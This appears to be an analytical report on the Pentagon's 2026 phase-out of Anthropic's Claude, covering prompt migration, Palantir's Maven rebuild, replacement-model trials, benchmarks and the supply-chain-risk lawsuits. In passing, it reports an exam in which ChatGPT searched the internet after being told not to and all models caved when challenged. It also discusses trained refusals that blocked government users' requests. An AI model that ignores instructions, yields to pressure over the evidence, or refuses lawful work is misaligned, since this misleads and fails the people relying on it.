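Research on moving prompts between models gives mixed results. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt written for one model often does substantially worse on another than a prompt tuned for that other model. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), borrowed prompts mostly made no difference or made results worse on a test of whether a statement follows from a passage, lowering accuracy by 1.4% on average.

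Other tests were more encouraging. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 pairings in which one model used a prompt optimised for another. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, although one made for a Qwen model failed on all five other models. Casey and colleagues were surprised by how well their old Claude prompt worked on other models. They rewrote it several times for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, both by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original.

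These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a borrowed prompt can improve a model's results and still do worse than one written for that model. The research also compares different kinds of prompts, and one that software has optimised for a particular model may fit it more closely than ordinary instructions written by a person. None of these tests used Claude Gov or military documents.

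The meaning of a prompt seems to carry over to a new model better than its formatting rules. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, an Amazon paper that used 128,000 labelled examples, found that task instructions transferred reliably, but rules for the output format and anything specific to one supplier needed adapting. Automatic translation matched experts' prompts and cut the rounds of manual revision by 97%. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar weakness when a new model took over mid-conversation. In one of its tests, the switch mainly disturbed format rules and requirements built up over earlier turns.

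If the same holds on classified networks, a prompt that produces a summary for an analyst should need less work than one whose output feeds directly into another program. Engineers could save time by starting with the prompts that feed other programs, because a small difference in format can stop those workflows.

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-English questions into database searches. Tursio's prompts passed every test on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k, but only 98% of them on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. One error came from a column called TIMES_LATE, which the newer models mistook for a time. GPT-4.1 also followed instructions more literally and no longer worked out unstated requirements, such as putting results in date order. After Tursio rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and more examples,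 GPT-4.1 passed every test.

A 2% failure rate matters more when a workflow has many steps. If ten steps each succeed 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole workflow succeeds only about 82% of the time.

### Palantir's work on Maven

Maven depended on Anthropic for more than the model that answered analysts' questions. On 4 March, Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with "Claude code". This probably means Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. One of the sources said that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of Maven. Reuters could not determine how long that would take, and Palantir declined to comment. Palantir had a strong reason to do the work, because its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion.

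A workflow built with Claude Code does not necessarily depend on Claude. If an engineer used Claude Code only to write a program, the program runs without Anthropic, although Palantir would need a different tool for later changes. But a workflow that sends requests to Claude stops working when Claude is removed. The source's talk of rebuilding suggests that at least some of Maven's workflows sent requests to Claude, but Reuters did not say how many.

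Eight days after the Reuters report, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that the company's products were integrated with Anthropic and would probably be integrated with other models in future, according to Bloomberg's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). He also said, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", in an interview that Mathews (2026) reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*. Palantir controlled this stack, the software layers around the large language models, so it could change the connections itself, but in mid-March Claude was still built into its products.

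Palantir was much more positive in October. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that people building AI applications choose which to use. Having several models available makes the next replacement easier to connect, but developers still have to rewrite prompts and test the results.

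Sankar also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, which gives the company a reason to describe the change as painless. Palantir has not said publicly which parts of Maven it rebuilt. The best clue to how long this took is Michael's remark on 10 September, reported by Vincent, that Maven's work had moved "months ago". If Michael was right, and Palantir started after Trump's order, the rebuilding took well under six months.

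### Replacing the model step by step

In an invented example, a headquarters has 40 workflows that use Claude and is considering three replacement models. It has 50 test cases for each workflow. One test case might be a set of old reports and the facts that a good summary of them should contain.

The engineers begin by listing every use of Claude. They search the code for its name, check the logs for requests sent to it, and ask users for their saved prompts. The logs reveal programs that nobody remembers, but they have to go back far enough to include requests from reports produced only once a quarter.

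Once the new models are approved, the engineers connect them to the applications, usually by writing an adapter, which is software that translates each request and reply into the form the other side expects. The engineers check that each model can open documents and use tools before they judge its answers, since Infineon's software could pass an accuracy test with its tools switched off.

They then run the old prompts on the new models and rewrite the ones that fail. Tripathi and colleagues describe repeating this, with the help of the new model's manual, until every test passes. A final round of older tests catches changes that fixed one problem but caused another. Tursio drew its 110 test questions from real customers' work and included ones it had got wrong before.

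For a time, the headquarters sends the same requests to Claude and to the candidate replacements, but shows users only Claude's answers. Engineers can then compare the models on real work without putting an operation at risk. This requires Claude to still be running, which is a good practical argument for a phase-out. If contractors had followed Hegseth's original post and dropped Anthropic at once, they would have had only saved answers for comparison.

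Checking the answers takes the most time. Running 50 cases from each of the 40 workflows on three models produces 6,000 outputs. Checking them at two minutes each takes 200 hours, or a week's work for five people. Checking Claude's own 2,000 answers would add about 67 hours. Only people with the right clearance can do this work on a classified network, so the headquarters can't hire temporary staff to speed it up.

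Average scores can hide serious faults. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive versions of OpenAI's GPT the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 on average, but did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. At that rate, the headquarters would get worse results on 166 of its 2,000 test cases even as the average improved. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so routine summaries might show fewer changes. But they compared models from one company, and switching to another company's model could bring more.

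The engineers therefore need to look at individual errors. A summary that leaves out a hostile ship is much worse than one with clumsy wording, but both can count equally in an average. The engineers also have to run each case several times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Five runs per case would raise the total to 30,000 outputs and the checking time to 1,000 hours.

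Another language model can do some of the grading, but it also makes mistakes. Casey and colleagues measured how often several automatic graders were wrong by comparing them with human judgments of 146 answers. On the company's own questions, the best grader accepted about 90% of correct answers but also about 38% of wrong ones. They allowed for these errors when comparing models, and counted "I don't know" separately because they preferred it to a confident mistake. The headquarters could do the same, with people checking a sample and every answer that could affect a strike.

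User training starts once the engineers have chosen a replacement model. Users need to see examples of the mistakes it makes on their own kind of work, because the checks they learned for Claude may not catch those mistakes. They may also have to move their saved prompts or learn which model to use for each task.

The last step is to cut off access to Claude. Anthropic could not do this on a classified network, because it had no control over a model after delivery. Pentagon staff, Palantir and the cloud provider had to block requests, remove the model's files and check that no copies remained. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that classified users could also get Claude through Amazon's Top Secret cloud, so removing it from Maven might not be enough. Blocking Claude for a day before deleting it is a sensible precaution, because staff can turn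 it back on while they fix any overlooked workflow that fails.

Some users gave up Claude months before the deadline. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith cited the department's recent guidance and said that the Marine Corps would not be using Claude as part of Maven, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. His remark doesn't show how much the Marines had relied on Claude, or whether they already had a replacement.

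### What contractors had to find and certify

Contractors had to do the same engineering on their own systems and also account for software they had bought from others. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a client bulletin from the law firm Taft, includes a checklist for contractors that begins with an inventory. The checklist recommends looking for Claude in federal contract work, bid preparation, and internal tools that handle government data. It also recommends checking other suppliers' online services, programming tools and AI assistants, any of which might use Claude without showing its name.

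Taft's next step is to read the contracts. A main contractor may have promised that its product contains nothing from a restricted supplier, and may have to get the same promise from its subcontractors. Taft expected the Pentagon to ask contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for it. The firm advised companies to write a plan for changing models and complete it before the phase-out ended.

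Removing Claude from past work was harder. Taft warned that companies might have to disclose or undo their use of Claude in preparing bids, finished products or software for the Pentagon. Deleting Claude from programmers' computers does not change the code it has already helped to write. A company that kept no record of that code could not easily find it, and replacing working code could introduce new faults.

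The Air Force Research Laboratory spelled out these duties in its 9 July memo, which set the 1 September target. Contractors had to look anywhere in their systems for products from Anthropic, its subsidiaries or its affiliates, according to Breaking Defense. They reported through a public online form hosted by Microsoft. Those that had already answered an earlier notice from the laboratory could ignore the new one, so some companies had evidently started before July.

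The form could take much longer to fill in accurately than its length suggested, because software companies often build on one another's products. Suppose a contractor uses an online service to translate technical manuals, and that service sends difficult passages to Claude through another supplier. The contractor has no account with Anthropic and may never have seen the name. To report correctly, it has to ask the translation company, which may have to ask its own supplier, so the contractor's certificate is only as reliable as their answers. Those answers can also go out of date if either company changes models.

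The Pentagon had narrowed Hegseth's ban to work on defence contracts, so contractors could still do other business with Anthropic, such as continuing to use Claude for civilian customers.

Read literally, the laboratory's request to search for Anthropic's products "anywhere" conflicts with that limit, because it would cover a contractor's civilian work. Mayer Brown had warned in July that some requests went further than the contracts required. Shared tools are the hardest case. If one team uses Claude to write code for both an airliner and a military transport aircraft, the company can't keep Claude for the airliner alone unless it separates the two projects.

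## How were the replacement models compared?

In early March 2026, the Pentagon had 25 power users start testing possible replacements for Claude. It has not released scores, rankings or a description of the tasks. Michael later said that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he gave no figures. Officials may know which model is most accurate on classified work, but they have not released enough information to show it.

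### The power-user trial

Nearly all the public information about the trial comes from the senior official quoted in the Bloomberg story that The Star reprinted in May. The 25 participants worked in five theatre commands, each responsible for a different part of the world. The official named only OpenAI and Google as developers of the models, so it is unclear whether the participants also tried Grok or used Claude as a baseline.

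The trial ran on a platform separate from Maven, but the official did not name that platform. It was probably not GenAI.mil, because ChatGPT did not become available there until 31 August. OpenAI and Pentagon officials also told Tucker that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, whereas the power-user trial was meant to find the models that best supported military operations.

People could try the models on a separate platform before Palantir had connected them to Maven, but a model that answers well on its own may do worse within Maven.

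The official said that in early results, models gave different answers to the same prompts, and each model did better when the prompts were changed to suit it. The differences don't show which answers were right. The improvement fits the research on moving prompts between models, but it makes a ranking harder to interpret, because a model might rank higher only because someone spent longer on its prompts.

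Some participants had expected to prefer Anthropic, but they objected less to trying other models than Pentagon officials had feared. Their willingness to try other models doesn't show that they preferred them, and they knew that their department had banned Claude. In March an official elsewhere in the Pentagon said that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report.

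The official declined to share measurements or interim rankings, but said the Pentagon might consider publishing its final evaluation. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. Keeping some of the results secret is reasonable, because a list of the mistakes a model makes on military tasks would help an adversary. But the Pentagon could disclose the number of tasks, the scoring method and each model's overall score without revealing much.

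### What 25 people can establish

Suppose 16 of the 25 users (64%) preferred one model to another. If they were a random sample of military users, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all military users who prefer that model would be about 45% to 80%. The interval includes 50%, so the result would not show that most of them prefer it. At least 18 of the 25 would have to prefer the model for the whole interval to be above 50%.

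Results for a single command would be even weaker. If four of its five participants preferred a model, the interval would run from about 38% to 96%. A trial with 250 randomly chosen users and the same 64% result would give a narrower interval, from 58% to 70%.

These calculations make the trial look more reliable than it was, because the Pentagon chose participants who used AI heavily. Their experience could have biased the results in either direction. Many had probably learned to work around Claude's weaknesses, which would make an unfamiliar model seem worse. They may also be unusually good at getting useful answers from any model, so an officer who uses the software once a week might do less well with the winning model. Adding more heavy users would narrow the interval without removing either bias.

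A small group can still find common faults. If a problem affects one user in ten, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 people will run into it. If it affects one in a hundred, the chance falls to 22%. A trial of this size could reveal that a search tool is awkward to use, but it might well miss a rare error that puts a strike in the wrong place.

The number of participants also limits measurements of accuracy less than measurements of preference. If each of the 25 participants had asked a model 20 questions with known answers, the Pentagon would have 500 answers to check. A score of 90% would then have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, or somewhat more if each person's questions were similar to one another. The trial could have produced good evidence about accuracy if its designers had included such questions, but the official did not say whether they had.

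### Michael's comparison

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", according to Vincent.

Michael did not say how many users he meant, what they asked the models to do, or which versions they compared. He said Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, so some users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with their memory of an older Claude. Their preference would still be relevant to the Pentagon, which had to choose among the models it could use, but it would not show that OpenAI's best model was better than Anthropic's. Michael had also led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as a success.

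The opposing evidence is no stronger. In the March Air Force Times report, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors described Claude as superior to the alternatives. One contractor called it "the best" and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. These sources were mostly anonymous and also gave no data. They and Michael could both be right, because they spoke six months apart and developers released new models in between.

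Some comparisons are about the software around the model. The official who praised Claude to Vincent was comparing it with GenAI.mil, which lacked agents and email access. Claude might have been just as frustrating under the same restrictions.

Even a reliable finding that users preferred ChatGPT would not show that its answers were more accurate. People can judge whether an answer is clear and easy to use, but they can't see what a summary has left out unless they read the original reports. They may also prefer a model because it agrees with them.

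Speed also needs a careful definition. Suppose one model writes a summary in ten seconds and an analyst needs eight minutes to check it, while another takes a minute but cites its sources so clearly that checking takes four minutes. The slower model saves the analyst more than three minutes overall. Response times also depend on the hardware a model runs on and how much it writes, so Grok's speed advantage might shrink on different machines or with longer answers.

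### The Army War College's exam

The most detailed public comparison of all four companies' models by a military institution put Claude first. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave the models the oral exam that senior officers at the college take after their core courses. Eight examiners on three panels questioned ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 through their voice modes in February and March. Every model got the same opening prompt. The examiners chose questions from the list used for students, asked their own follow-ups and graded the answers with the students' marking guide.

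All four models passed. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.33, Claude averaged 3.98, ChatGPT and Grok each averaged 3.38, and Gemini averaged 3.28. Only Claude's lead over the other three was statistically significant.

The exam also suggests why Michael's users might have reached a different verdict. An officer with two minutes to decide might well choose a model that an academic had marked down for being brief. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok usually gave a first answer lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Claude sometimes paused for so long that examiners wondered whether it had heard the question, and with one panel it then spoke for nine or ten minutes. One examiner gave it an A+ in every category for thoroughness, while another preferred a student who states an opinion and defends it.

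The follow-up questions exposed faults that a polished first answer could hide. ChatGPT described an outdated system for setting military requirements as current, and searched the internet after being told not to. Gemini's answers got worse during the exam. All four models tended to back down when an examiner challenged them. This is worrying in intelligence work, where an analyst with a mistaken theory needs a model that will stick to the evidence.

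This was a small pilot, and the examiners knew they were assessing AI. Their judgments were not always consistent. One gave the models grades averaging in the A range but predicted below-average or failing grades in a later survey. The 57 grades came from only three panels, and examiners gave several grades for the same performance, so Claude's lead is probably less certain than the statistical test suggests. An oral exam on strategy is very different from summarising secret reports in Maven. All four models also had newer versions by September.

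But readers can find these weaknesses because Boyce and colleagues disclosed the model versions, the number of grades and how much the grades varied. They also released the prompt, the marking guide, the examiner surveys and the statistical code, so another military college can repeat the exam. The Pentagon has released none of this for the power-user trial.

### What a stronger test would measure

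A better test would begin with the work analysts do. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) based the test in *CyberThreat-Eval* on the daily routine of a large company's cyber-threat analysts, who sort incoming material, search for more detail and then write a report. They point out that analysts rarely face multiple-choice questions, and that the usual automatic scores reward answers that share words with a reference answer even if they lack the details an analyst needs.

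A readable draft also has to be verified. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on AI in investigations, most studies do not distinguish between drafting a report and producing verified intelligence. In one test of the same three stages, models could produce structured drafts while sorting and searching, but none could write a report that analysts would accept on a complex question such as who was behind an attack.

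To measure accuracy, testers need questions whose answers they can trace to particular documents. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) has 5,525 such questions and answers, based on 415 reports from governments, think tanks and other organisations. The Pentagon could build a secret version from old classified reports and use it to count the facts each model left out and the claims it invented.

Some test questions should have wrong answers that sound right. In one example from *SALUTE* (2026), a set of tests on military doctrine and defence news, a model has to explain why a unit would postpone part of its land surveying while GPS is working. Two small general-purpose models chose a plausible answer that was too broad, while a model trained for defence work got it right. A user without the right training could easily have accepted the wrong answer. All three models were much smaller than the Pentagon's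 candidates, so the result can't be used to rank ChatGPT or Gemini.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests the safety of models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and other military doctrine, and measures accuracy and refusals separately. This matters because a model that refused every request would never recommend an illegal strike, but would be useless to a commander. The 21 models tested varied substantially in how well they followed the rules. The Pentagon could have used a similar test to check whether the replacement models refused fewer lawful requests than Claude, and whether they also helped with more unlawful ones.

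Models also need testing under wartime conditions, when reports are missing or wrong. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios taken from wars since 1945. It found that reliability depended heavily on how complete the information was and on how far engineers had compressed a model to fit weaker hardware. Real battles make the scenarios realistic, but a model's training data may include the outcomes. Developers can also train their models on any published test, so the Pentagon would need some tasks that no supplier has seen.

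The power-user trial could have covered much of this with a few changes. Participants could have rated answers without knowing which company's model wrote them, and specialists could have checked the same answers against the source documents. Running every task with both the original and adapted prompts would have shown how much of a model's score came from rewriting the prompts. The Pentagon could also have recruited some occasional users and included Claude while it was still running.

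Testing the models for accuracy and safety would have taken longer, and the Pentagon had only a few months. Asking experienced users which model they liked was a sensible first step, because analysts may avoid a tool they dislike even if it is accurate. But to choose a model for intelligence or targeting, the Pentagon also needs accuracy and safety results, and it would have to collect them again whenever a supplier delivered a new version.

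Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, has been preparing to change models regularly. In April its chief AI officer said it was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, possibly including open-source Chinese ones, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command intended to test and deploy the strongest models regardless of politics. These systems would make it much easier to run the same tasks on each new model, though someone would still have to check the answers.

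## What has Anthropic's court challenge changed?

Anthropic's lawsuits let civilian agencies use Claude again and freed defence contractors to use it in work for other customers, but did not stop the Pentagon from removing it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California threw out one of the two supply chain risk designations, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. That designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the department. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

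### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic received two letters from the Pentagon on 4 March, according to the law firm Wiley. One invoked Section 3252 and the other the 2018 Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March, but no single court could hear the whole dispute. It challenged the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's post in Judge Rita Lin's district court in San Francisco. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the 2018 act.

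Lin therefore had no power over the second designation, which was the only thing the D.C. Circuit could cancel. Anthropic had to win both cases to clear its name completely.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
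| What officials can exclude | A supplier of equipment for national security systems | A supplier of information technology, from an agency's contracts and from subcontracts for its work |
| Safeguards | Consultation, a written finding and notice to Congress | A written finding, and notice to the supplier with a chance to respond |
| Result for Anthropic | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

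Congress passed Section 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law covers systems used for purposes such as intelligence, command of forces and weapons. It does not allow the defence secretary to bar a company from other agencies, or to make contractors stop dealing with it on unrelated work.

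Under either law, the official must find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Hegseth made both findings about Anthropic on 3 March.

### The California rulings

Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, which docketed the case on 2 April, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Both sides asked Lin for a final ruling on the written evidence, without a trial, and she heard them on 30 July. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live blog of the hearing, Parloff (2026) called the designation unprecedented.

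The government had dropped much of Michael's original case by the time Lin ruled on 27 August. In March, he had warned that Anthropic might have hidden access to Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government still argued that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids.

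Lin found that officials' actions were inconsistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic was a saboteur. In February, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy it.

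Anthropic also won on the statute. Lin held that the company did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk and that the designation was arbitrary. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, which she found were not harmless. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the officials who recommended the designation cited an analysis from the chief information officer and attached Michael's four-page memorandum. Nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures they had considered. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors failed because no part of Section 3252 authorised it.

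Finally, Lin held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. She sided with the government only on smaller points, rejecting Anthropic's separation-of-powers argument and ruling for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps.

Thayer, who supported the Pentagon, agreed with Lin that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security. He complained that she gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. But Lin did not require the Pentagon to accept a supplier that restricts lawful uses. She described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" and objected to the penalties it added.

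### The D.C. case before the ruling

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the second designation until the court decided the case. The company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed to a contradiction, since the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months but was forbidding contractors to use it.

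On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to halt the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They did not decide whether the designation was legal, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Pentagon's label stayed in force while the wider government ban remained blocked (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

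Outside groups, including 149 former judges, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity, filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon.

The judges' questions at the 19 May hearing foreshadowed their votes. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Henderson telling the lawyers, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness". Katsas and Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that they also suggested AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough to act.

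Meanwhile, Anthropic had asked the Pentagon to reconsider. Hegseth refused on 3 June, and the company told the court the next day. A second Anthropic petition, probably challenging that refusal, also came before the D.C. Circuit. On 24 June the judges combined the two cases and called for another round of written arguments.

Lin ruled in August, while the D.C. Circuit judges were deliberating. The government told them that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", so Anthropic's victory in one case did not help it in the other, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority largely agreed. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252 and its narrower definition, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

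### The meaning of "manipulate"

The judges disagreed over the word "manipulate." Nobody had shown that Anthropic sabotaged Claude or put anything malicious into it, so the second designation was lawful only if Anthropic might "otherwise manipulate" Claude to deny or disrupt its use.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao, writing for the D.C. Circuit, reasoned that a developer that trains a model to refuse tasks might be manipulating its design, because the refusals deny the customer a function. They cited Anthropic's own statement that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. They added that the argument over Claude's role in an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

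Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic also argued that it has no "kill switch" and cannot reach a model after delivery. Katsas replied that the military could not depend on AI systems "trapped in amber" and that the Pentagon will need newer versions, each of which Anthropic shapes in training.

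According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson reasoned that "manipulate" must refer to subversive or deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Clearinghouse's summary says the opposite, that she thought Anthropic did fit the definition. That can't be right, because she would then have had little reason to dissent on the statute. The summary is probably missing a "not". The law professor Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), confirms she found that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

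The text partly supports each side. Congress had the 2010 wording available in 2018 and changed "an adversary" to "any person" and "subvert" to "manipulate". Both changes broaden the wording, so they are unlikely to be accidental. Congress also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the others do not require malice.

But if "manipulate" covers every deliberate limit on a product, the rest of the list is almost redundant. Sabotage and malicious functions would already count as manipulation, so Congress could have left them out. The broad reading also covers many ordinary business practices. A software company that caps the number of users under a licence has designed its product to deny a function, and nobody would call that a threat to national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on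 a dictionary at key points and argued that Congress had described the threats it had in mind quite differently.

The majority's reasoning also depends on which restrictions matter. Anthropic's two bans were only promises in a contract, which can't make a model stop working. The refusals Anthropic trains into Claude can make it stop working, but the best-known example, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it and could check for unwanted refusals then. Testing would not catch every unwanted refusal, so some risk would remain, as it would with any supplier's model.

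According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to give in to Hegseth or risk the same label. OpenAI clearly runs that risk, since it says it can update the filters around its model while the military is using it. Under the majority's definition, such updates are at least as much "manipulation" as anything Anthropic did to Claude Gov. Hegseth would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work.

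That second requirement may not restrain a defence secretary much. Anthropic had argued that the Pentagon could stop buying from it. The majority replied that Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. This makes some sense, because ending Anthropic's own contract would not have kept Claude out of products that other companies sell to the military. But the Pentagon could have written a requirement into those companies' contracts without finding that Anthropic endangered the country.

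The ruling has also worried suppliers with no stake in this dispute. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, called it troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and said it added to contractors' uncertainty. CCIA had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Free speech

The two courts interpreted different statutes, so their readings are compatible. Their constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile, because both cases concerned the same events and depended largely on Michael's memorandum.

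To win a retaliation claim, a company must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Katsas and Rao accepted the first two points but rejected the third, mainly because of the order of events. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an award in July 2025 and then sought more of its business. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay urging safeguards on AI weapons, and the talks continued. Hegseth acted only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term. The same judges had already called that refusal the "impetus" in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quoted.

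The timing of Hegseth's action doesn't show whether Amodei's refusal or his criticism prompted it, because Amodei made both in the same public statement.

Lin gave more weight to what officials wrote. In his post announcing the ban, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Katsas replied that such rhetoric seldom helps a court judge whether an action is lawful, and that the post was mainly about access to Claude. Michael's memorandum is harder to explain this way. He listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen, which made criticism part of the official justification.

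The majority's best evidence is the ultimatum of 24 February, which strongly suggests that Anthropic's refusal caused the break. Hegseth told Amodei that he would designate Anthropic if it did not accept the contract term, which implies that signing would have ended the dispute whatever the company had said in public. The ultimatum does not explain why the Pentagon did more than end the contract. Lin's explanation was that officials wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic.

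The courts were also judging different acts. Lin considered Trump's order and Hegseth's post, both of which contained insults, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the formal determination. Henderson did not decide the free speech question, so only two judges supported the D.C. Circuit's ruling on it.

### Notice

Under the 2018 act, an agency must warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. The agency head may delay these steps if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. Hegseth claimed urgency and signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic learned of its exclusion in an email the next day.

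The majority held that any mistake was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June. Because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge", it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority rejected the constitutional complaint on similar grounds, holding that the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to act before hearing from the company. Lin had found no urgency that could justify this.

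Lin's view of the urgency is more convincing. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months and was using it in a war, so a delay of two or three weeks to hear Anthropic would have added little danger. It is less clear whether the error made any difference. Hegseth had said on 27 February that his decision was "final". Anthropic could fairly complain that the later review was a formality, but a hearing before Hegseth in early March would probably have ended the same way.

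### What the rulings did to the removal work

No court ordered the Pentagon to stop removing Claude. The March injunction came closest, since it suspended the order and the post that had started the phase-out. But Judge Lin limited it to restoring the situation before the afternoon of 27 February, and the Pentagon was already free to change suppliers then. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quoted her as writing that the injunction did not bar "any lawful action that would have been available" on that date.

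The injunction made more difference outside the Pentagon's classified work. Civilian agencies could return to Claude, and contractors no longer had to fear losing their military work if they used it for a civilian customer.

It may also explain why Davies left out the phrase "unacceptable supply chain risk" when she reissued her removal order on 2 April, though this is an inference. She could have kept the phrase by citing the 2018 act, because the second designation was still in force. But the D.C. Circuit did not decide whether to suspend that designation too until 8 April, and a memo that relied on neither designation would stand whatever the court decided.

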